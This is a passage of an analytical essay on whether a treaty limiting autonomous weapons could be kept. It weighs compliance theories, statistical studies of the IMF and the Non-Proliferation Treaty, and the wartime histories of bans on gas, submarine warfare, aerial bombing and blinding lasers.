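- Each state acts as one person, with no generals, courts or voters who disagree.
- Arming is always a stable outcome too. If each side expects the other to arm, neither gains by complying alone, so the condition shows that restraint is possible without showing that it will happen.

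Governments' guesses about how quickly anyone could detect a forbidden AI weapon already affect diplomacy. Fearon argues that governments have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to monitor. They may discuss how to monitor it, accept vague commitments for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The November mandate to "elaborate" an instrument without settling its form could be one of these vague commitments. It could equally be the result of hard bargaining, since the states that resisted a protocol may have expected better terms in 2028.

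### Breaches that nobody planned

The model treats every breach as a choice to cheat, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think deliberate cheating is rare. They assume that states tend to comply with their treaties, and they admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for years but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to add these up. They think the opposite assumption, that states break their word whenever it benefits them, is equally impossible to prove.

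Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Officials don't have time to constantly reassess every treaty, so they follow the rules by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade everyone else. Ministries also argue over a treaty for years and usually end up with one they can accept. Some limits also bring benefits that are easy to overlook when considering only military advantage. During the Cold War, American defence officials repeatedly testified that treaties with the Soviet Union made its forces more predictable and planning easier.

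When states break treaties, Chayes and Chayes usually blame one of three causes: ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time needed to change. All three would make a limit on military AI harder to keep. Armies could sincerely disagree about what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires. Reviewing and testing every update to a weapon's software takes engineers and lawyers that many armies don't have, whereas any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Modifying weapons already in service would take time. Chayes and Chayes would answer such breaches with clearer definitions, technical help, consultation and more openness, and they would tolerate some of them. They point out that police accept traffic on American highways running about ten miles an hour over the limit, and that a treaty can likewise survive considerable deviation.

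An example from Chayes and Chayes shows how hard it would be for a state to prove that its software follows a rule. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, while Congress insisted on the traditional reading of a treaty that banned testing their components. A legal unit in the Pentagon reviewed each planned test and approved those in which some design feature, often a power limit, kept the item from working as a component. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, outsiders could not necessarily see the design features, and Washington would probably not have accepted similar Soviet tests. A state whose drone software requires a person to approve each target would be in the same position, because it could comply in good faith and still be unable to show it.

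Another example suggests that tolerance can encourage violations. The same treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some about 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably close enough, and the United States did not react. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought that American silence had encouraged this. Chayes and Chayes instead stress that Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar while the treaty stayed in force.

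### Easy rules and hard ones

Most states may keep most treaties because the treaties require little change in their behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether her district's 75% cut in rehearsals has done any harm. She counts the mistakes in 15 of its concerts and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same small number in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras now play easier pieces.

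Governments choose their treaties, so high compliance may mean only that they avoid difficult ones. Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by the "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would charge each other tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods. The largest cut that any threat of retaliation can sustain is about 37%, and it requires permanent retaliation. Deeper treaties need harsher punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

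The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma with a shallow rule, one that barely changes what armies do. Suppose each state gets 1 when both arm, 1.4 when both comply, and 1.5 when it cheats. The right side of the condition becomes 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the rule survives a lag of 15 periods instead of six, so nearly every state would keep it even though it would accomplish little.

Downs and colleagues found that Cold War arms control agreements required little restraint. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at their existing numbers, and its 1979 successor would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The later treaties that made deep cuts came as the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing, so they are poor evidence of what rivals will accept. The article's example of deliberate cheating is Japan, which secretly and systematically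 broke the limits of the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. American officials missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding to those they knew about or suspected.

Much of the experts' September report restates existing law, so it looks shallow by this measure, and most parties would probably comply with it if it became a treaty. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go deeper, at least for an army that wants them. Downs and colleagues would expect such an army either to stay out or to cheat unless it feared a response that would hurt it at least as much as cheating helped. The response needed depends on the army's gain rather than the victim's loss, so matching the violation may be too weak a punishment.

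Downs and colleagues also disagree with Chayes and Chayes about gradual treaties. Chayes and Chayes recommend starting with weak duties and tightening them, and the "framework protocol" that the Geneva negotiators discussed in November resembles this method. Governments used it to protect the ozone layer. Their 1985 treaty required little, and they then agreed in 1987 to cut ozone-destroying chemicals by 50% and in 1990 to phase them out completely. But Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the 1987 agreement mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Even if the method works, it needs governments to become more willing to accept limits over time, and an army that comes to depend on autonomous drones may become less willing. Downs and colleagues do accept that limits can tighten without punishment when new technology, prices or ideas reduce the temptation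 to cheat.

### Knowing what counts as a breach

The political scientist James Morrow argues that the laws of war support reciprocity by creating shared expectations before the fighting starts, so that each side knows which acts the other will treat as violations and answer in kind.

Suppose, in an extension of the prisoner's dilemma, that each period carries a one in ten chance that one side mistakes innocent conduct for cheating, and that both sides then arm for good. The value of complying falls from 30 to about 20.5, and the agreement survives a lag of only three periods instead of six. A rule that removed the misunderstandings would restore the six-period limit, even if neither side became more honest. But a rule that required "human control" without defining it could lead to more accusations and shorten the life of the agreement.

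Morrow's theory therefore suggests that limits are more likely to hold when an enemy can recognise violations from outside. Soldiers could tell that a forbidden type of machine had attacked them, but they could hardly tell whether the operator of a permitted drone had selected a truck before the radio link failed. An army would also need to distinguish a policy of violations from one unit's mistake, since responding to a mistake as if it were policy could end the restraint.

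*Human Rights, the Laws of War, and Reciprocity* (Posner, 2010) also argues that reciprocity makes the laws of war largely enforce themselves, unlike human rights law, where no other government gains enough from punishing an abuse. Reciprocity could help enforce a limit on autonomous weapons between two armies that both have them, since each could retaliate in kind if the other broke it. A government fighting rebels who have no such weapons would not face that threat.

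### Taboos, armies and politics at home

Richard Price, who studied chemical weapons, and Nina Tannenwald, who studied nuclear ones, argue that some weapons become taboo. Leaders who feel a taboo regard using the weapon as something a decent country does not do, and expect others to despise those who use it, so they do not calculate the advantage of using it each time. In the model, a taboo lowers both payoffs from having the weapon, T and P. If P falls below S, a state would comply even if it knew its rival was cheating.

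The ICRC's claim that no algorithm should determine whether a person lives or dies could support such a taboo. India's objection in September to stigmatising new technology suggests that at least one government thinks a stigma would harm its interests. But a taboo needs a line that ordinary people can see, and an explosive drone causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose the target. Armies are also getting used to weapons that cross that line only in the last seconds of an attack.

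Jeffrey Legro argues that military organisations keep the rules that suit their preferred way of fighting and resist those that don't, so two countries bound by the same treaty may behave differently. An air force that prizes its pilots might welcome a rule requiring a crew aboard nuclear bombers, as the American general who wanted a crewed B-21 presumably would have. A drone force organised around autonomy would look for ways around a limit, or for an interpretation that exempted its weapons. If Legro is right, creating an Autonomous Warfare Command could weaken a future limit before anyone drafts it, because its officers' careers and doctrine would be built around the weapons.

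Courts, military lawyers and voters can also hold their government to a rule in ways that foreign governments cannot. The law professors Eyal Benvenisti and Amichai Cohen see the law of war partly as a way for governments to control commanders and for commanders to control troops. *Eyal Benvenisti and Amichai Cohen on 'War as Governance'* (Opinio Juris, 2013) contrasts this approach, which depends on arguments within the state, with standard rational choice theory. A general who can't tell what an autonomous unit will attack may want a limit for his own side's sake, whatever the enemy does.

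Legal advice can influence decisions even in a grave crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers argued that the United States could not lawfully use force without approval from the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes believe this argument contributed to Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike, though they don't claim it was decisive. Abram Chayes was the department's legal adviser at the time, so he knew the debate well but also had some stake in showing that its lawyers mattered.

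Domestic enforcement is uneven. It requires a court willing to hear the case, an officer willing to object or a press able to find out, and secret rules such as the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine make all three less likely. Democracies can also break treaties without breaking their own laws. An American appeals court held in 1972 that Congress could set aside a treaty and that the other branches could do nothing about it. Still, if states comply mainly because of domestic pressure, a limit would constrain governments that face independent courts and newspapers more than those that don't. This would give the sceptics' argument that limits handicap democracies a firmer basis than the claim that authoritarian governments are simply less honest.

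These explanations can overlap. In a review of theories of compliance, Simmons observed that scholars who emphasise norms hardly rule out coercion. She also observed that some leading realists, who explain politics in terms of power, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

### Restraint against a suspected cheat

The theories disagree most about a deep limit that nobody can verify. Suppose two armies at war have both accepted the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One of them is losing its remotely piloted drones to jamming. Its intelligence officers suspect, without proof, that the enemy already lets drones choose which soldiers to attack. Its engineers could send out an update within a week that lets its drones do the same.

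Goldsmith and Posner would expect the army to install the update. The prisoner's dilemma leads to the same prediction, since neither side can count on discovering the other's cheating in time. Morrow's prediction would depend on whether the army could establish what the enemy was doing, because it cannot respond to a breach it cannot identify. Price and Tannenwald allow that a government might refuse the update even if it is right to suspect the enemy of cheating. Legro would ask whether the officers in charge of the drones had ever accepted the ban.

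The disagreement leads to opposite advice about what to negotiate now. If a taboo can form around machines that choose human targets, a ban agreed before armies depend on them could hold without software inspections. But if restraint depends on catching and punishing violators, the same ban would last only until one army suspected the other of cheating, and negotiators should start with weapons that inspectors can count.

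## Do treaties change what states do, or do states sign what they already meant to do?

These theories are hard to tell apart with statistics. If treaties restrain governments, members should behave better than similar states that stayed out, but similar states are hard to find because each government decides for itself whether to join.

### The selection problem

Suppose 100 countries can build autonomous weapons that target people, and 60 of them sign a treaty banning such weapons. Ten years later, a researcher counts the armies that have fielded them anyway. The researcher also knows which armies wanted the weapons before the treaty existed.

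| Army's attitude before the treaty | Signatories that field the weapon | Non-signatories that field it |
|---|---|---|
| Had little use for it | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Wanted it badly | 8 of 10 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| All armies | 13 of 60 (22%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |

The bottom row shows that signatories field the weapon about a third as often as other countries, but only because most signatories had little use for it, which is a case of selection bias. The two rows above it show no effect from the treaty. Armies with little use for the weapon behaved alike whether or not their governments signed, and so did armies that wanted it.

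Now suppose the treaty does restrain some eager armies, so that four, rather than eight, of the ten that signed field the weapon. The total for signatories falls from 13 to nine, which is 15% of signatories, and the gap between them and other countries grows from 41 percentage points to 48. A researcher who had only the bottom row would see a large gap in both cases and could not tell whether the treaty had restrained four armies or none.

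Nobody has a reliable list of what each army wanted before its government signed a treaty. Researchers have to infer this from indirect evidence, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

### A promise to the International Monetary Fund

The most detailed argument about method concerns currency rules, for which there are far more data than for weapons. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international business. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable members that had not signed.

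Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and argued that selection explained much of this difference. In the raw figures, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and other members in 76%. But the IMF generally urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries about to sign behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which the sick choose to take the drug and the healthy choose not to, so that comparing the two groups afterwards would not show whether the drug works.

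Her statistical model tests for motives missing from the data, such as a government's conversion to open markets. Some countries sign when their measurable circumstances make it unlikely. If the same countries also restrict payments less than those circumstances predict, an unmeasured motive probably explains both. Among signatories she found a clear correlation of this sort, about −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. After correcting for it, she estimated that the promise made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and that the effect nearly vanished in the second.

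Von Stein concluded that the treaty works mainly as a screen, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that do not mean to comply. Screening can be useful even if it changes nobody's conduct, since it helps investors decide which governments to trust. A treaty on autonomous weapons would screen less well if any government could ratify it without first having its weapons checked.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that signs in good faith may later face a temptation it did not foresee, and its promise gives it a reason to resist that a non-signatory lacks. Countries may also have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, which would make part of the improvement before signature an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and doubted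 it, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and worse afterward.

Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the calculation. Von Stein had changed several parts of the original method, including how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed only her correction for hidden motives, the effect rose from 13 points to just 16, so most of the drop from 27 points came from her other changes, which they accepted as reasonable. They objected more strongly to one variable that predicted signature almost perfectly, because such variables make estimates from this type of model unreliable.

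Their own test tried to match each country that signed in the fifth year of a six-year window with one that had not signed but had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also looked at measurable signs of commitment to open markets, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points.

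Matching cannot correct for motives that leave no measurable trace, and it changes which countries the result describes. In one matched sample, about 70% of signatories restricted payments at the start of the window and 66% still did just before signing, so matching seems to have left out many countries that had already reformed. The result therefore describes mostly countries that still had something to give up, which are the ones that matter most for arms control.

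Both studies found at least a temporary effect, though its size remains uncertain. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods "highly imperfect". The stakes also differ, because a government that keeps a currency promise may lose some control over its economy but doesn't risk losing a war.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Statisticians have also studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All its members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that in the treaty's first 50 years only North Korea withdrew, and no country built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

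Much of that record could be selection, because many members never wanted the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* contrasts them with governments that wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, or to get nuclear technology, and then found cheating too risky. Every member has a reason to claim that it never wanted the bomb, so the data cannot separate the two groups. Few countries have built the bomb and programmes are secret, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result. Of 13 quantitative studies, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

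A treaty can constrain leaders who would never have signed it, so what states intended when they signed cannot explain every case of compliance. A new government that wants nuclear weapons may inherit membership in a nonproliferation treaty from predecessors who did not want them, and leaving would mean expelling inspectors and revealing its plans. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons constrains later leaders less, because each administration can rewrite it.

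Countries may join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty because they already meant to comply, and Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared members with non-members that were about as likely to ratify the treaty and were otherwise similar. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. CSIS considers this the most advanced attempt to isolate the treaty's effect, and reports that hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Such differences are plausible, though, because a government that wants the bomb tries to hide the evidence.

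Even a perfect estimate of the treaty's effect would include the effects of inspections and of governments' threats to punish violators with sanctions or force. A limit on military AI with neither might have much less effect on what states do.

Results also vary between treaties. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu combined matching with estimates of governments' preferences to study three human rights agreements. The convention on women's rights improved protection, but the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect. Governments can hide torture more easily than discriminatory laws, which may be part of the reason, and they could hide a software setting even more easily.

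### Conduct in war

Studies of the laws of war come closer to the subject of autonomous weapons, and their findings conflict. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states, even when the signatories were democracies or both sides had joined the treaties. The data better supported their own theory, which starts from what armies expect to gain by killing enemy civilians.

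*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that democracies that had ratified a treaty on the conduct of war were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other governments. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified.

The two studies partly measure different things. For his later book, *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow scored each country's compliance on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. He did this separately for every pair of enemies in the interstate wars between 1899 and 1991, according to Adam Chilton's review in The New Rambler, *Gaming the Laws of War*. A treaty could improve the treatment of prisoners and do nothing for civilians, so treaties could have an effect across the nine subjects but none on civilian deaths.

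Reciprocity can also hide a treaty's effect when only average compliance is compared. Suppose that in ten wars between parties to a treaty, both sides keep the rules in five and both break them in the other five. In ten wars between non-parties, one side always keeps the rules and the other always breaks them. Half the armies comply in each group, even though the treaty has made each army's conduct depend on its enemy's. That dependence protects soldiers and civilians only while both sides comply.

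Morrow interprets ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply. Like von Stein's screen, this signal could be accurate even if the treaty did not change the democracy's behaviour. But if ratification does change behaviour, and only in democracies, a ban on autonomous weapons would restrain Britain more than Russia, as the sceptics fear. Valentino and colleagues found that treaties did not restrain democracies either, which weakens that fear but also gives supporters of a ban little reason to expect it to work.

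Morrow's 2007 study found lower compliance on issues where individual soldiers had more scope to commit violations. In his book, he argues that compliance also tends to be lower where control is decentralised or monitoring is difficult. If the same holds for autonomous weapons, compliance with a ban would depend much on who controls the software. If any operator can turn on automatic target selection from a menu, thousands of people could breach the ban. If only a central office can release the update that allows it, a government can more easily enforce the ban on its own troops, though it could also order a breach across the whole army at once.

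Morrow also argues that first violations usually come early in a war, and that a late first violation is more likely to come from the winning side. Watching only the side that is losing its drones to jamming would therefore be a mistake.

All these data start when fighting begins and leave out confrontations that never became wars, so they can't show whether a rule helped to prevent a war.

### Whether voters care about the law

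Treaties may also work through public opinion, which researchers can study without the selection problem by using survey experiments. Typically, everyone reads about the same military action, but only a randomly chosen half learns that it violates international law. If that half supports the action less, by more than chance would explain, the legal information caused the difference.

In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to follow the laws of war. His results gave qualified support to research suggesting that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to comply too. If the same is true of autonomous weapons, voters might support a ban only until they heard an accusation, even an unproven one, that the enemy was breaking it.

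Experiments of this kind measure only one step between a strike and a change in policy. Respondents get a clear description of what happened, but after a real strike, such as the one on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the public may not know whether a person or a program chose the target. Even when opinion shifts, it influences policy only if leaders have reason to fear voters.

### Testing a ban on autonomous weapons

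These studies would be hard to repeat for a ban on autonomous weapons. If supporters negotiated one outside the CCW, its first members would probably come from the roughly 100 countries that already want binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out. Most members would have had no such weapons even without a ban, so the informative cases would be governments that signed although their armies wanted the weapons. Ukraine might become one, but there could be too few such cases for any statistical method.

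Even research on other weapons has few cases to draw on. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers the period from the end of the First World War to the present but has only 22 cases, so it compares combinations of conditions, such as great-power rivalry and demilitarised areas, instead of estimating an average effect.

Researchers would also need to know who broke the ban. The IMF consults its members every year about their restrictions, and inspectors visit nuclear sites, but no comparable record exists of whether people or programs chose the targets in a war. Random errors in judging compliance would make a treaty that worked look weaker than it was. If members hid forbidden weapons more carefully than other countries did, a useless treaty would look effective.

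Comparing members with non-members would also miss any effect on countries that stayed out. Suppose two groups of armies use autonomous weapons against people equally often, and one group joins a ban. The ban makes such attacks disreputable everywhere, and both groups halve them. A researcher comparing the groups would find no difference and might conclude that the ban had failed. To see the effect, the researcher would need to know how often armies made such attacks before the ban, and few armies are likely to publish that.

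## Which past bans on weapons held in wartime, and which collapsed?

Weapon bans are too few and too different from one another for most statistical methods. A historian can instead trace one ban from its negotiation through wartime and ask why armies obeyed or broke it.

### A survey of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. Of the 44, 26 were at least broadly successful and six failed outright. The others lapsed quickly, collapsed later, had mixed or partial results, or left no evidence either way.

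Their explanation builds on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each listed features that make a weapon easy or hard to control. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Crootof counted a ban as successful only if states had enacted it and it had limited the weapon's use.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and isn't very useful, and that usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. A limit that states want can still fail. It is most likely to hold if the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, armies can keep to it in battle, each side can see whether the other complies, and few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that complete bans hold better than rules allowing some uses,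 and that a rule's legal status makes little or no difference to its success.

In their table, nine of the twelve rules that aimed only to avoid unnecessary suffering, usually that of soldiers, were at least broadly successful. Of the eight that aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, just the landmine and cluster munition bans of 1997 and 2008 broadly succeeded, while the six earlier ones failed, lapsed or had mixed results. The form of the rules may explain part of the difference, since several of the failed ones let armies use a weapon against soldiers but not near civilians. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because much of the case for limiting them rests on protecting civilians.

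The survey is a weak test of its own factors. Its table does not record a weapon's usefulness, how clearly the ban draws its line or how visible breaches are, so readers cannot use it to check whether those features go with success. Scharre and Lamberth inferred the factors from cases whose outcomes they already knew. For example, the First World War showed that gas was of little use, but the German generals did not know that in 1915.

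The cases are also hard to weigh equally. One row covers a gun law of Henry VIII, another covers five nuclear agreements reached between 1972 and 2011, and submarines take up two rows. The table omits weapons that nobody tried to restrict. Because success means restraint, a rule can count as a success without having any effect. For example, no state has put weapons on the Moon, but few had a reason to.

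The evidence for the finding about legal status is also thin. None of the six informal or non-binding arrangements in the table failed outright, but an unwritten understanding that broke down would rarely leave a record.

### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Armies began experimenting with chemical weapons within weeks of war breaking out in 1914. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August. Germany fired 3,000 projectiles filled with a chemical irritant at British troops in October, and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. These attacks achieved nothing, and in January the gas liquefied in the cold.

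On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, although it had already fired gas projectiles twice. Germany had acted partly out of fear, because it knew about the French grenades and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison-gas shell.

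A few months later the British released chlorine at Loos, where the wind blew it back over their own men. Both sides were soon firing gas shells and had stopped pretending to comply with the ban. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, because few troops with protective gear died from it. It had little effect on the war's outcome.

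The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but let states go on making and storing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it. These reservations made the protocol close to a promise not to use these weapons first.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they hardly used it against one another, even while they were destroying cities. Treaties against gas existed in both world wars, so a treaty alone cannot explain why the second was different, although the 1925 treaty was broader and closed the loophole that Germany had exploited at Ypres. Armies had also learned that gas would gain them little against masked soldiers and that the enemy could retaliate with gas. In terms of the repeated prisoner's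 dilemma, the gain from cheating was small and punishment would come quickly.

The lag was short because everyone had kept stocks. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that armies might have found restraint easier if they had not owned the banned weapons when war began. The opposite seems true for gas, because stocks made the threat to retaliate believable.

The protocol probably helped by setting a limit that enemies could recognise without talking to each other. Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, observed that "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. Governments could also enforce the limit within their own armies by keeping gas in central stores, so that no junior officer could start a gas war by mistake.

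Legal obligation seems to have mattered less. The United States and Japan had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s. The United States still did not use gas. Japan used it in China, which had none, but largely avoided using it against American troops, who could have retaliated with gas. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, a case missing from Scharre and Lamberth's history. Germany used gas to murder people in the Holocaust.

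The gas ban therefore held between armies that could punish each other, and most victims of gas could not retaliate. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco describes a similar gap in the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which many colonial powers claimed applied only to wars among European nations.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the older law of naval warfare, a warship could sink an enemy warship on sight, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to give a warning and make sure the crew were safe. A submarine could hardly do this. It relied on stealth, and once it surfaced to give a warning, even a lightly armed merchant ship could ram it or open fire. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

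German submarines mostly kept the rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told them they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In November 1914 it declared the whole North Sea a military area. Germany replied in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it said it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because submarines could not effectively follow the rules.

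In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. Germany limited its submarine attacks after American protests, but abandoned those limits in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April. The breach thus did Germany serious harm, though through the response of a neutral power that had lost citizens rather than retaliation by enemy submarines.

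After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, arguing that the problem was how Germany had used them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 instead repeated the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships and protect their crews, although this was no more practical than before.

On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow these rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and any ship with a radio could now report a submarine's position to the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that were clearly hostile, sailed without lights near Britain, or used their radios when stopped, and it later widened these exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

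In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, and had to decide what remained of the rules on submarine warfare. It did not convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had violated the 1936 protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. The judges did not base his ten-year sentence on these violations. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that his submarines had fought without restriction in the Pacific from the first day. The rule remained law, but the tribunal would not punish Dönitz for breaking it because the Allies had done the same.

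Military value explains most of this collapse, because submarines could cut off the supplies of an island at war. The threat of retaliation in kind did little to deter Germany, which was under blockade and probably had less merchant shipping to lose than Britain. Submarine crews also had to give up their protection each time they obeyed the rule. The breach killed merchant sailors and passengers, including people from neutral countries.

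### Bombing from the air

In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. In 1907 they renewed the ban and forbade attacks on undefended towns by any means. Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship soon after war began in 1914, killing nine civilians. Its later raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people.

Jurists tried again in 1923 with draft rules that no government adopted. The draft prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but it let aircraft bomb a town near the front if the troops there were "sufficiently important" to justify the danger to civilians. Two enemies could both apply such a rule sincerely and still accuse each other of breaking it.

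When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany immediately bombed Polish cities anyway, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended towns and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

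Hitler was more careful with Britain, which had bombers. He at first prohibited air attacks on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first, and later kept for himself any decision to bomb cities in reprisal. Britain also avoided bombing targets on land until May 1940, when German aircraft killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then attacked oil, rail and industrial sites in German cities, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit the cities indiscriminately.

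On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. By the end of the war, the Royal Air Force estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40% destroyed. Scharre and Lamberth blame the escalation on accident, miscalculation and emotion, since neither government had decided that bombing civilians would serve its interests. But they also report that British aircraft had been hitting German cities since the spring, so the lost crews may only have hastened a collapse of restraint that was already under way.

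Belief in the weapon's value also mattered. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force after the First World War, had claimed, apparently with no evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Civilian morale did not break in Britain or Germany. The law gave leaders little to coordinate on, because it made bombing a matter of place and degree. Polish civilians suffered first because their government couldn't retaliate. The threat of retaliation protected British and German cities for about a year, but then each side bombed the other's civilians in retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, report that Morrow found the same tendency across 48 wars, with one side's violations almost always leading to violations by the other.

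### Blinding lasers

By the mid-1990s several armies could have fielded lasers that permanently blind people. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Human Rights Watch 1995) reported that the Chinese company Norinco had exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair and advertised it for injuring eyesight, and that on 31 August 1995 the United States had approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. Six weeks later, on 13 October, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding lasers (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin 1995) reported that the most senior officials of the Clinton administration had intervened to reverse a 22-year-old policy that allowed laser weapons on the battlefield.

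The American contract and the Chinese advertisement suggest that two large militaries were interested in the weapon, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that the protocol had an effect. They do not show that either military would have bought it in quantity. But the American government approved prototypes in August and accepted a ban in October, so it probably changed its mind under pressure from the negotiations.

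The protocol on blinding laser weapons bans only the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover range-finders, targeting lasers or lasers that blind someone by accident. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it contains no means of verification and does not prevent development or stockpiling. Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* accused China of a clear breach after an official military newspaper wrote in December 2015 that the country had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". But the protocol does not ban possessing such lasers or aiming them at night-vision equipment, which the newspaper also mentioned. Showing a breach would require evidence that China had used the weapons to blind people or had transferred them.

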